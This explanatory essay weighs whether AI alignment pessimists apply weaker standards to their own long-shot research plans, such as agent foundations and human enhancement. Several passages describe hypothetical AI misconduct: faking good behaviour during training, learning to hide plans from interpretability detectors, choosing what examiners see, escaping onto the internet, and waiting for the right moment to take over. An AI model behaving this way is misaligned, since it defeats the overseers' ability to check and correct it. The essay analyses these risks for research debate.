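# Do AI alignment pessimists hold their own long-shot plans to a lower standard?

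## The charge and the people it is made against

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or people generally, want it to pursue. Most of this work is prosaic alignment, which looks for ways to get good behavior from the kind of AI companies build today by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Researchers train models on human judgements of their answers, give them written principles to follow, and do interpretability research, which studies the insides of the networks to find out how they arrive at an output.

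A smaller group of researchers, the alignment pessimists, thinks this work will very probably fail once AI becomes more capable than people. Many of them put what hope they have in long shots (or moonshots), plans that even their backers think are unlikely to work but worth trying. Critics accuse the pessimists of a double standard, saying they search prosaic alignment for any possible flaw but excuse the same flaws in a mathematical theory of agents or a programme to make humans smarter.

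### The pessimists

The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000. With Nate Soares, MIRI's president, he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that if any group uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task, it will kill everyone. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a network's outputs score well, but they can't tell from those numbers what the system will aim at in new surroundings. Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), recalls that Yudkowsky once put a newspaper columnist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5 percent. Kraus finds that estimate premature because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would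 actually defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

In *AGI Ruin*, his long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky does not claim that any of the difficulties would be beyond human science given a century and unlimited retries. He doesn't expect us to get either. Much of the dispute over double standards is about which plans are assumed to have that much time.

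John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of how minds form concepts, became pessimistic later. He gave his original research programme, *The Plan*, better than even odds of working in time, so he did not then consider it a long shot. By December 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, he had given up hope that the field as a whole would mature, though he kept his own plan. He wrote that most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", like the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where he can see, and that they pick problems they can make progress on over problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

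Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), which means finding ways to raise human intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he starts from two assumptions about existential risk (X-risk), here the risk that AI destroys humanity. He assumes that everyone dies if anyone builds artificial general intelligence before someone solves alignment, and that alignment is extremely hard to solve.

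Backers of provable safety, one of the four long shots below, hold more varied views about risk. Some expect catastrophe by default, while others think only that a dangerous technology should come with proofs of safety. The charge of a double standard applies only to those who have also dismissed prosaic alignment.

### The four long shots

Agent foundations is mathematical research on ideal reasoning, decision-making and goal-directedness. Its backers hope a good enough theory would let people understand an AI's goals, and give it better ones, before it is powerful enough to do harm.

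Provable safety is the plan to accept an AI system only if there is a mathematical proof that its effects stay within stated bounds. The proof needs a formal description of both the system and its surroundings, and a computer can then check each step of the proof.

Brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain. If the model is faithful, the emulated person keeps their human values and could perhaps work much faster than the original on problems such as alignment.

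Intelligence enhancement means raising human intelligence biologically, mainly by selecting or editing genomes. Benson-Tilsen has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. The hope is that such people could solve alignment where today's researchers can't.

Some of these plans depend on a halt, meaning an enforced international stop to the development of more capable AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that human enhancement cannot run alongside an AI race, because even researchers cleverer than Einstein would need years or decades. They call enhancement very uncertain and recommend it as the most promising of several things to try after a halt. Since 2023, MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of research.

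### Three claims in one charge

"Double standard" conflates three complaints. Any one could be true while the other two are false, so it helps to name them.

The complaint is that pessimists demand more of rival work than of their own. They are said to reject a prosaic proposal if any objection to it goes unanswered, but to accept a long shot they favour if it has some chance of working.

Critics can cite Wentworth's own writing. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he takes it as given that most of the field is streetlighting, and apologises for not arguing the point. A later reviewer of the post objected that most work in many fields is poor, though a few people do good work anyway, so expecting better of alignment sets a very high standard. Wentworth was no milder in his 2025 update to *The Plan*, where he mentions half a dozen common "Dumb Ideas" for alignment and calls them all doomed.

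Being rude about a plan doesn't mean holding it to a higher standard, though. The 2024 post refers readers to earlier writing that argues the case, including a survey in which Soares reviewed various research proposals to explain why he thought the central problem was neglected. He also set out to name proposals he thought had some promise, which someone who rejected everything on principle wouldn't do.

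Critics say pessimists assume kinder conditions for human enhancement than for prosaic alignment. In their account, pessimists judge prosaic alignment in the world as it is, with companies racing and perhaps one chance to get things right, and enhancement in a world where governments have already stopped the race. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile essay on the whole movement, describes Yudkowsky's plan as waiting indefinitely for unrelated breakthroughs in human enhancement.

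Yudkowsky and Soares openly state the condition, as their supplement shows. The question is whether they would give prosaic alignment the same decades. Soares, at least, has considered this. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he imagines that the world halts AI progress and asks who would then get permission to continue. He still expects trouble. Regulators would face many teams, each offering some reassurance, such as that its model rarely misbehaves or that its tests show the model can't deceive anyone yet. None would have a theory for telling a real solution from a fake one, and even a good theory would have to work on the first attempt that mattered. His answer is open to doubt, but he did allow mainstream work the better conditions when he assessed it.

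One form of the complaint is that pessimists spend years looking for problems in prosaic alignment but very little time looking for them in their own plans. They would then find fewer flaws in their own plans even if they applied the same standard to both and assumed the same conditions.

The same essay by Soares is a fair example. He argues for his three obstacles at length, then recommends uploading in a couple of sentences at the end. He concedes that uploading is "fraught with peril" but expects those perils to be "more surmountable", and he hopes to write more about this later. A defender might reasonably say that an essay about obstacles to alignment doesn't need to include a full account of uploading. But his recommendation depends on a comparison between the two sets of perils, and he examines only one set there.

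Benson-Tilsen is a harder case for the critics, because in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) he asks for counterarguments and allows that he might talk himself out of the work. He also admits that he had always taken it for granted that more human brainpower is good, and the first reason he gives for thinking that it lowers the risk from AI is partly that Yudkowsky says so. A pessimist would probably not accept either from an AI company.

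He then wrote the second part, an essay on how his own programme might make things worse. Very clever people may be drawn to AI research, so enhancement could speed it up, especially blue-sky research, which depends most on difficult ideas and which regulators would struggle to detect. Alignment research might also speed up but still not finish in time. He assumed that everyone would have access to enhancement, so he couldn't use the easy defence that only good people would get it. He doesn't believe every item on his list, but he says some of them gave him real pause.

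### What would count as a double standard

Critics of this kind of reasoning most naturally turn to *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. An isolated demand for rigor is a strict requirement that someone imposes on a view they dislike and forgets about everywhere else. Alexander imagines the ancient philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody steps into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus explains that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow is not the one the rancher bought. Yet when he puts his takings in the bank, he is happy for the banker to treat him as the same man when he comes back for them.

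Another of Alexander's characters, the Science Czar, is closer to the present case. He rejects a study supporting the minimum wage because its statistical threshold is too loose. When the economists return with a study that meets a stricter threshold, he objects that it shows only a correlation. When they run a controlled trial across the countries of the world, he worries about unpublished results. Each objection is sound, but when someone shows him a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants that points the other way, he declares the matter closed.

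Alexander's test is whether a critic would apply the same argument elsewhere. The Czar's first three objections don't show a double standard without the restaurant example. Alexander has no complaint against the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the statistics behind IQ but, by Alexander's account, is just as skeptical of everything else.

The test is easy to misuse, because a difference in verdicts can look like a difference in standards. Suppose a town's bridge inspector requires every bridge to hold three times the heaviest load it will ever carry. Two builders submit the same timber span, which holds 12 tonnes. The first wants it for walkers, who would weigh at most 3 tonnes together, so it needs to hold 9 and she approves it. The second wants it for 20-tonne lorries, so it needs to hold 60 and she rejects it. If the second builder complains of favouritism, he is wrong, because she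 applied the same rule to both.

But favouritism could produce the same two verdicts. The inspector might set a higher bar for the lorry bridge, requiring it to hold three times its expected load and the footbridge only one and a half times. She might assume kinder conditions for the footbridge by estimating its load from a wet day when nobody was out. Or she might give the footbridge a lighter search, looking at it from her car but testing every bolt on the lorry bridge. The firm can only detect these differences by seeing how she reached her decisions.

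Asymmetric scrutiny means applying a stricter test to a disfavoured plan than to a favoured one when no relevant difference justifies it. Most of the argument is about whether such a difference exists, since pessimists can point to at least three that might be relevant.

The first difference is factual. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned". They argue that somewhat cleverer people would have much the same brains and social feelings as everyone else, whereas nobody knows how to put such motives into an AI. If that is right, a demand to show where good motives will come from is much harder to meet for AI than for enhanced humans.

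A lower standard may also be reasonable for an enhancement programme because its failure may do less harm. A programme that produces nothing wastes money and time, while a misaligned superintelligence, on the pessimists' account, ends everything at once. But a programme that does produce enhanced people can also fail, if those people go off and build AI. Benson-Tilsen's second essay is about that risk.

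The plans may also serve different purposes. Showing that an idea deserves research money takes much less evidence than showing that a company can safely rely on it to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for research money for enhancement, and they do not claim that it makes it safe to build anything now. But this difference no longer excuses a lower standard once someone offers a long shot as the reason to give up on prosaic alignment. They then have to show that the long shot is the better bet, not just that it is worth exploring.

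A fair test of the charge asks the same questions of everyone. Pessimists repeatedly make five demands of prosaic alignment (the five tests), and we can apply all five to each long-shot plan, under the same assumptions about time and about a halt. The plan's defenders can then say which differences matter. Past disputes are also evidence, such as a public argument in 2021 over whether MIRI held other people's research to a standard that its own could not meet. We can also use any lists of flaws that backers have written about their own plans.

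If some unevenness survives all that, it still needs an explanation. The unkind one is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Psychologists have tested for it in experiments. Another is the instrument effect, the tendency to see a problem as the kind one's own skills can solve. Wentworth, for instance, reports that physicists tend to see ways into the hard parts of alignment where others see none. The reviewer who complained about Wentworth's high standard read most of the post as an objection to other people's taste from someone who likes physics-style approaches.

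## The standard pessimists apply to mainstream alignment

No pessimist has published this standard as a checklist. It is scattered through their arguments, above all in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* and the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five demands keep coming up. An alignment method must:

1. hold when the system becomes far more capable than anything its makers have tested;
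2. work on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would kill everyone;
3. rest on an understanding of what goes on inside the system's mind;
4. be checkable by present-day people;
5. arrive in time, without speeding up dangerous AI along the way.

The results Yudkowsky asks for are surprisingly modest. He says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, if it did something big enough to stop anyone else from building a worse one. He wants good reason to believe, before anyone switches the AI on, that it won't kill literally everyone. He says he doesn't care which method provides that reason, and he doesn't require a mathematical proof or an AI that shares human values exactly. The five tests explain why he and Soares think even this standard is out of reach.

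### Behavior that outlasts the training

Yudkowsky points out that nobody can train a model on actions that would kill the people evaluating it. Developers therefore have to teach the system good behavior while it is too weak to hurt them, and that behavior has to carry over once it is strong. Some of the tasks he has in mind, such as building molecular machines, are also too expensive for any company to fund a million failed attempts, so an AI that does them will be doing something very different from what it was trained on.

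He expects some problems to stay hidden until late. A model can't behave well in order to fool its trainers until it is clever enough to think of doing so. If this deception starts about halfway through the sequence of problems, he reasons, half of them will appear only after it has started. Soares makes a similar point by imagining a country that is considering making a man called Bob dictator. If Bob behaved well in a trial as mock dictator of a small town, that would be little evidence of what he would do with an army, because he would know the townspeople could still beat him up.

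Yudkowsky argues that an AI's goals wouldn't improve along with its intelligence, because the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. Training fixes a model's wrong ideas about physics because they produce bad predictions, but a model with a slightly wrong goal can score perfectly on every case its trainers thought of. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for a long time the desires it gave them led them to have children. Contraception then let people satisfy those desires without having children.

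Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at about 5 percent, thinks this comparison starts from a mistaken premise. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and each person then learned their values afresh. Pope compares the genome to an AI's training code, and the connections in a brain to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A modern person who uses contraception is therefore a new learner raised in new surroundings. The pessimists worry about one trained system moving to new surroundings, which Pope would expect to change behavior less. He adds that ancient humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it, whereas an AI is exposed to human values throughout its training. The lesson he draws from evolution is just not to reward an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy,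 because developers often don't know exactly what their reward systems reward.

If Pope is right, the pessimists lose their best example of the failure they predict, but they can still argue that nobody can test an AI in advance in the situation where failure would be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument without relying on evolution in the supplement to their book, under *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They say that whatever makes an AI seem friendly in conditions like its training will probably not keep it friendly once it has new technology and new options. In another section, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they say an AI could act nicely 95 percent of the time today for many reasons that would not save anyone later. Both arguments concern situations nobody has seen yet, so good behavior today can only be weak evidence against them.

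### One try

Adler explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book divides the future into two periods. In the first, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second.

*AGI Ruin* gives examples of where the line falls. A system has crossed it if it could get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients of a dangerous machine, or if it could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked. Engineers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but Yudkowsky thinks practically all the danger comes from being unable to learn from a mistake that kills them.

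A good theory would not remove the problem. Soares compares a future theory of AI minds to Newton's mechanics, which passed every sort of test for two centuries and is still good enough to put a satellite in orbit. But anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The signs of this flaw were small, such as a slight oddity in Mercury's orbit. An alignment theory could fit all the laboratory data and have a similar flaw. One lesson Soares draws is to ask as little as possible of the first powerful AI.

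Some readers argue that an AI that wants to take over also has to succeed on its first attempt, since a failure would alert everyone. Yudkowsky expects a clever AI to wait until it sees almost nothing to gain from another month's delay. That's a fair answer for a patient and well-informed AI, but it is less convincing for the clumsier systems that may come first, whose blunders would give people a chance to react.

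Yudkowsky also says that having only one try and having too little time would each threaten humanity even without the other. A halt would deal with the shortage of time but would not give anyone a second try, so a plan that waits for a halt and then builds a superintelligence still has to work the first time.

### Understanding the mind

Training shapes a model's behavior. According to *AGI Ruin*, nobody has a general way to put a chosen property inside the model or to verify that it is there. Researchers could graph which words a network attends to, but they couldn't tell from that whether it was planning to kill anyone.

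Yudkowsky argues that being able to read an AI's plans would not be enough. Suppose a company finds that a medium-strength model is plotting murder. It can refuse to run the model, but it still doesn't know how to build a stronger one that isn't plotting. If it trains the model until its detector stops flagging bad thoughts, the model will lose some of them and learn to hide others. Yudkowsky therefore wants knowledge that engineers could use to design models, which a lie detector would not provide.

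Soares describes such knowledge more specifically. Researchers would be able to write, by hand, small programs that do parts of what trained networks do, and to predict strange failures before anyone encountered them. Several teams with those skills would have competing theories of how AI minds will work at a larger scale. He calls today's interpretability work a foundation stone for that science, which is a more favorable view than pessimists are usually portrayed as holding. He also expects the details to be a horrible mess once people can see them.

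### Checking the answer

People would need to check both the AI's plans and the method that is supposed to make the AI safe. Yudkowsky thinks they will fail to check the plans because a smarter mind considers options that people don't, and its actions have effects all over a world that people only partly understand. He argues that if humans can foresee everything a plan will do, the AI that wrote it must be weaker than they are in the plan's field, and he doubts that any such plan could save the world. An AI that understands its situation can also choose what its examiners see.

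In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold. They say a person's belief that they have solved alignment is not yet much evidence that they have. For the same reason, they reject the popular idea of getting AIs to do the alignment research, since people would have no way to tell a good AI-written proposal from a bad one. Soares adds that a regulator would have to keep refusing companies with money and status, without being able to say what the companies were missing.

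Barnett, a critic of MIRI, is more hopeful about checking because he thinks judging an answer is usually easier than producing one (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*). A student can follow a proof they would never have found. But all the steps of a proof are on the page, while the effects of a plan for the world economy only appear later. The more alignment work resembles the proof, the better his argument applies to it.

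This test is a problem for the pessimists too. If experts can't tell a real solution from an attractive mistake, someone with a mathematical theory of agents can't easily do so either.

### In time, and without helping the race

In 2022 Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five other groups would be able to as well. A safe but weak AI would not help then. He says a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from building something lethal six months later.

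So he wants the first careful group to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something big enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would take, not to advocate it. This requirement makes the other four tests harder to pass, because a method that only makes a modest assistant safe doesn't count. A halt would make a pivotal act much less urgent, though he says it would have to stop both hardware and software progress everywhere.

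The second half of the test comes from the first of Soares's three obstacles. (The second is that officials can't distinguish real solutions from fake ones, and the third is that new theories tend to fail on their first real use.) He thinks most research that helps people aim an AI will also help them make it more powerful. Anyone who works out how a network operates internally will notice where it is inefficient, probably before they see how to change its goals. Other people can then use those discoveries to build a more powerful system.

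A commenter under Soares's essay answered with the history of the Wright brothers. In the commenter's account, the brothers spent most of their effort testing wings to build better gliders and solved steering once the gliders were good enough, although people sometimes praise them for working out how to steer before they added an engine. The story supports Soares's claim that control and capability develop together, but it challenges his gloomy conclusion, since the combination worked out well for the Wrights. However, people can build another glider after a crash, and they may not get a second try with advanced AI.

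The more mainstream researchers discover about the inside of a network, the better they do on the third test and, if Soares is right, the worse they do on the fifth. Soares recognizes this, and it is one reason he wants the world to stop entirely rather than pause to give alignment researchers more time. But it means that good interpretability research can count against prosaic alignment whether it succeeds or fails, so it matters a great deal whether any long shot avoids the same problem.

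In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also complains that AI developers take less care than engineers take over an ordinary bridge. He writes that in a world that survives, key people look for the flaws in their own plans rather than leaving that to others. Expecting the same of people who propose long-shot plans applies Yudkowsky's own standard to them.

### Models that understand human values

The best-known argument over whether pessimists apply these tests fairly began with Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. The post concerns GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which answered moral questions sensibly and mostly did what people meant.

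Older writing from MIRI had led many readers to expect something else. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie obeys in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the Disney scene in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. In both stories, the instruction leaves out most of what the speaker wants.

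Barnett says MIRI's researchers described two difficulties. One was to write down, in a form people could use, a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person would. The other was to make an AI care about that function. He argues that GPT-4 made the first look much easier, because anyone could ask it about an outcome and get a reasonable verdict, and that MIRI should therefore think alignment is somewhat easier than it had thought. He doesn't accuse MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

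Barnett has good evidence that MIRI once took the first difficulty seriously. He quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cites an essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI that contains the idea "the genie knows but doesn't care". People now use that phrase to mean that an AI could understand an order and ignore it. In Barnett's reading, Bensinger was warning about an AI that cares too much about the exact goal its programmers wrote and not at all about what they meant.

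MIRI's defenders reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. Barnett himself quotes Soares as saying that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. Soares recalls people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value. In his essay on the three obstacles, he says that good answers to moral questions are mostly evidence that a model can predict what people want to hear. The defenders also think that "pretty good" moral judgement falls well short of what a superintelligence would need. Barnett calls that standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the parable, which was about capturing an ordinary person's judgements.

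The discussion went badly. A year later, Barnett said he had worded his point carelessly and restated it in terms of behavior, saying that current models follow instructions as people intend them, not to a disastrous literal extreme. One reviewer called the post extremely important but poorly executed, and blamed its confrontational tone for the lack of progress. Another thought the whole community had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023, and that MIRI's defenders had attacked claims Barnett never made.

 

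Barnett has the better case on the history. MIRI's writers did list the first difficulty, and it turned out smaller than they had suggested. How much this should change their overall view depends on how much of the view rested on that difficulty, and Soares says very little did. Still, treating GPT-4's success as irrelevant is somewhat lopsided, because pessimists would presumably have counted it in their favour if GPT-4 had behaved like Mickey's broom.

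### Knowing and caring

Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only be predicting human morality, or even lying about its motives, but he finds it more plausible that its good behavior generalizes as a person's would. Language models predict text, but Pope argues that this doesn't show they want to, any more than water wants to flow downhill. He therefore sees no reason to imagine a hidden goal behind the behavior.

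Pope also objects to one of Yudkowsky's favourite challenges, getting an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. He argues that training instils a tendency roughly in proportion to the number of examples of it. There are almost no examples of people copying strawberries and a huge number of people acting on human values, so acting on human values should be much easier to teach.

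In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position. He grants that a mind can know what honesty is without being moved by it. But today's models learn human concepts very early, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations.

Carlsmith is also a lead author of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses in training and which describes the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a response to it, calls the models' grasp of human values good news but doubts that this grasp would survive a powerful search for better and better outcomes. Taller people tend to weigh more, but the tallest person in a country is rarely the heaviest. Similarly, Claude and humans might agree about ordinary choices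 but disagree badly about the extreme options that only a very capable AI would find.

The same post includes a calculation that supports the other side. Suppose a correct description of morality takes 100 yes-or-no answers, and each person has a 0.1 probability of getting each answer wrong. The average person gets 90 right, and the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But if people make different mistakes, the majority will be right on nearly every question, so a model that learned from all of them could have better judgement than almost any of them.

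That works only if the mistakes are independent. Yudkowsky says that people who rate AI answers make regular, predictable errors, and that a model trained on their ratings will learn them too. Averaging over more people doesn't remove a mistake they all share. The post concludes that Anthropic should put more weight on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its makers correct it, because nobody yet knows which of these stories is true.

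### How well researchers can read a network

Interpretability is the part of prosaic alignment that comes closest to the third test, and it has had setbacks. *The Story So Far* describes a hopeful period when tens of millions of dollars went into the field and people imagined solving alignment by tracing the circuits a model uses for moral reasoning. By 2024 and 2025, researchers were confused again. Methods that worked on artificially simple AIs had failed on real language models, and teams mapping the same AI reported different results.

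Even a reliable map of a network's parts would not be enough for a method to pass the third test. Similarly, someone who knows every word in a foreign language may still miss the plot of a novel. Researchers would also have to work out from the parts what goal the whole system pursues, and then how to build a system that pursues a different one.

### Could any capable mind be understood that well?

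A commenter on *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* was annoyed by the idea that serious alignment work would rest on a detailed mechanical understanding of intelligence and human values. The commenter thinks we will never have that understanding and that it's a mistake to ask for it. Early AI researchers tried to build minds from clean rules, and could not get a machine to do something as simple as fetching milk from the fridge. Neural networks succeeded because they store a huge number of special cases.

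The commenter compares minds to software. The typesetting program TeX is compact because its users have to learn its rules, while Microsoft Word needs a vast amount of code because it lets people put almost anything anywhere. On this view, any mind that copes with the real world, including a human brain, is like Word and has no short, elegant program inside. Nobody will be able to plot such a mind's course like a rocket's, and the most anyone could guarantee is that it will end up somewhere in an acceptable region.

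One reader replied that if this is true, it's frightening, because people could never understand a smarter mind well enough to hand over control safely. Another pointed out that programmers can change Word by learning its overall structure and looking up the details when they need them. Researchers have also found some tidy mathematical structure inside networks, for example in how a model represents the days of the week. So it may be possible to pass a weaker version of the third test, which requires people to understand only the parts of the system that matter for its goals.

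If the commenter is right, every capable mind fails the strong form of the standard. That could be a reason not to build any such mind, but it can't be a reason to prefer one kind to another. John David Pressman has argued that someone who distrusts opaque AI this much should also distrust greatly enhanced humans and uploads. A pessimist who wants to trust a human brain then needs another reason, such as long experience of how people behave, and has to explain why experience of AI systems can't justify trust in the same way.

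### The cost of failure

The main defence of the high bar is that a research programme can fail without doing much harm, while a failure with superintelligence would be catastrophic. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity usually survives people's mistakes, as it survived the overconfidence of alchemists, but that superintelligence is the exception.

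Someone who funds a long shot with a 5 percent chance of working and refuses to launch a superintelligence with a 90 percent chance of going well may be applying the same rule to both. Let p be the chance that a plan works, B the benefit if it does and C the harm if it doesn't, both compared with not trying. The plan is worth trying when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). It therefore needs better than a 1 percent chance if the benefit is 99 times the harm, and better than a 99 percent chance if the harm is 99 times the benefit.

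When a plan is judged "compared with not trying," the acceptable odds depend on how dangerous not trying would be. Yudkowsky can accept terrible odds from a powerful AI because he assumes that otherwise some other group will build a deadly one. After a halt, not trying would be much safer, so the odds would have to be far better under the same rule. Pessimists therefore can't use the odds they would accept in a race as the standard after a halt.

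The defence also has to compare the pessimists' research with other research. Most prosaic alignment work is research, and a failed interpretability experiment doesn't kill anybody. Pessimists answer that the results make AI more powerful and give companies false confidence. That may be true, but then the harm comes from what other people do with the research, and they could do the same with a mathematical theory of minds. Soares's first obstacle applies to most potentially useful alignment research, whoever does it.

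Several long shots also end in a powerful mind. Agent foundations research is supposed to produce the knowledge needed to build one. An emulated person might think much faster than anyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced humans who can eventually design a superintelligence, and if that design is wrong, the failure would do as much harm as one by OpenAI or Anthropic. It makes sense to fund such work on slim odds because little harm is done if the research fails. But once somebody proposes to switch on what it produces, C is as large as it was for the AI companies, and the plan needs the same odds of success as theirs.

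## Agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI was founded to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people, which is almost the opposite of its present aim. Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, according to its own strategy statement announcing its later move into policy. It then spent years building a community of people who took the risks of AI seriously, and in 2013 it made agent foundations its main work.

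In 2017 MIRI began trying to build software on new principles, and it kept the technical details private. It said it would also continue agent foundations, its mathematical research programme from 2013, much of which is public (MIRI 2017). The two programmes are easy to confuse. Outsiders have mostly assessed the mathematics, but MIRI's well-known admission of failure in 2020 was about the software.

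### What the mathematics was for

A chess program is separate from the board it plays on, it can list every legal move, and nothing that happens on the board can rewrite it. A powerful AI in the real world would have none of these advantages. It would be part of the world it had to model and much smaller than that world, and it would have to reason about itself. Its parts might also work against each other. MIRI calls this subject embedded agency. The usual theories of rational choice assume an agent more like the chess program, and MIRI's researchers looked for where those theories fail.

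The first research agenda, published in 2014, justified this as groundwork. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* argues that theoretical work done now would make it easier to design aligned systems later. Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, explained the aim more fully as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. As an example, he recalled being puzzled at ten that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondering what happened if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he could think about it clearly. The best mathematicians of 1700 had been just as confused, and he was no better a mathematician than they were, but he could learn the concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

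Soares thought alignment research still lacked the concepts it needed. Researchers talk about "aiming" an AI at a goal, but he admitted that he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense if asked to explain the word. He used AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, as an example. Nobody worries that it will take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the world consists of. Hunter-gatherers did it without knowing any physics, and while believing that forests were full of spirits.

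Yudkowsky hoped that answers to agent foundations questions would give later developers a clear view of the problem, though he did not expect the answers to show anyone how to build an aligned AI. He compared the situation to trying to land on the Moon before anyone has invented calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known result of this work, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Soares was a co-author, and Benson-Tilsen now works on human intelligence amplification.

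MIRI's researchers started from a gap in probability theory. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, then every true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner has to be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10 percent, but the standard theory doesn't allow that answer.

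Garrabrant and colleagues fill the gap with an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every share. The price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence, so 10 cents means 10 percent. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. The traders are computer programs that choose what to buy and sell based on the prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the market more briefly.

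A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n. A trader can keep selling shares for ever, as long as it limits how many bets are unsettled at once. It collects 30 cents per share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. If the price were 5 cents, another trader could buy shares and make an average of 5 cents on each. Unless there is some quick way to predict the digits, only a price that settles near 10 cents leaves both traders with nothing to gain. If there is a quick way, a trader can use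 it, so the prices have to reflect it too.

The same reasoning shows that each price must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time.

The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard. The program simulates a growing collection of traders and sets each day's prices so that together they gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have. They designed their reasoner to have just two, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and then proved that the other ten follow. These ten include coming to know its own beliefs without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and trusting its future beliefs more than its present ones. Such trust matters for an AI that might rewrite itself,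 since it would have to decide whether to trust the new version.

It's an elegant result, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The program wastes computing power and has no way to decide what is worth thinking about. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that might be. A reasoner could post absurd prices for the first billion days, behave perfectly afterwards and still count as a logical inductor. A logical inductor also has beliefs but no goals, so the theory doesn't say how to give an AI good ones. In 2018 Soares made the modest claim that the result gave at least a clue about why people use words like "probably" when they talk about mathematics, and that real AI systems might reason in a similar way.

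### How theorems would make an AI safe

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, examined how MIRI's agenda, also called "highly reliable agent designs", was supposed to reduce the danger from AI. They found that supporters' account of how it helps "has been vague" and that people had made four different cases for it, sometimes without saying which they meant.

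The most modest argument for this research is that it has some use. Studying decision theory, for instance, could reveal how an AI with a faulty decision procedure might go wrong. This argument is easy to defend, but it doesn't show that anyone should put the work first.

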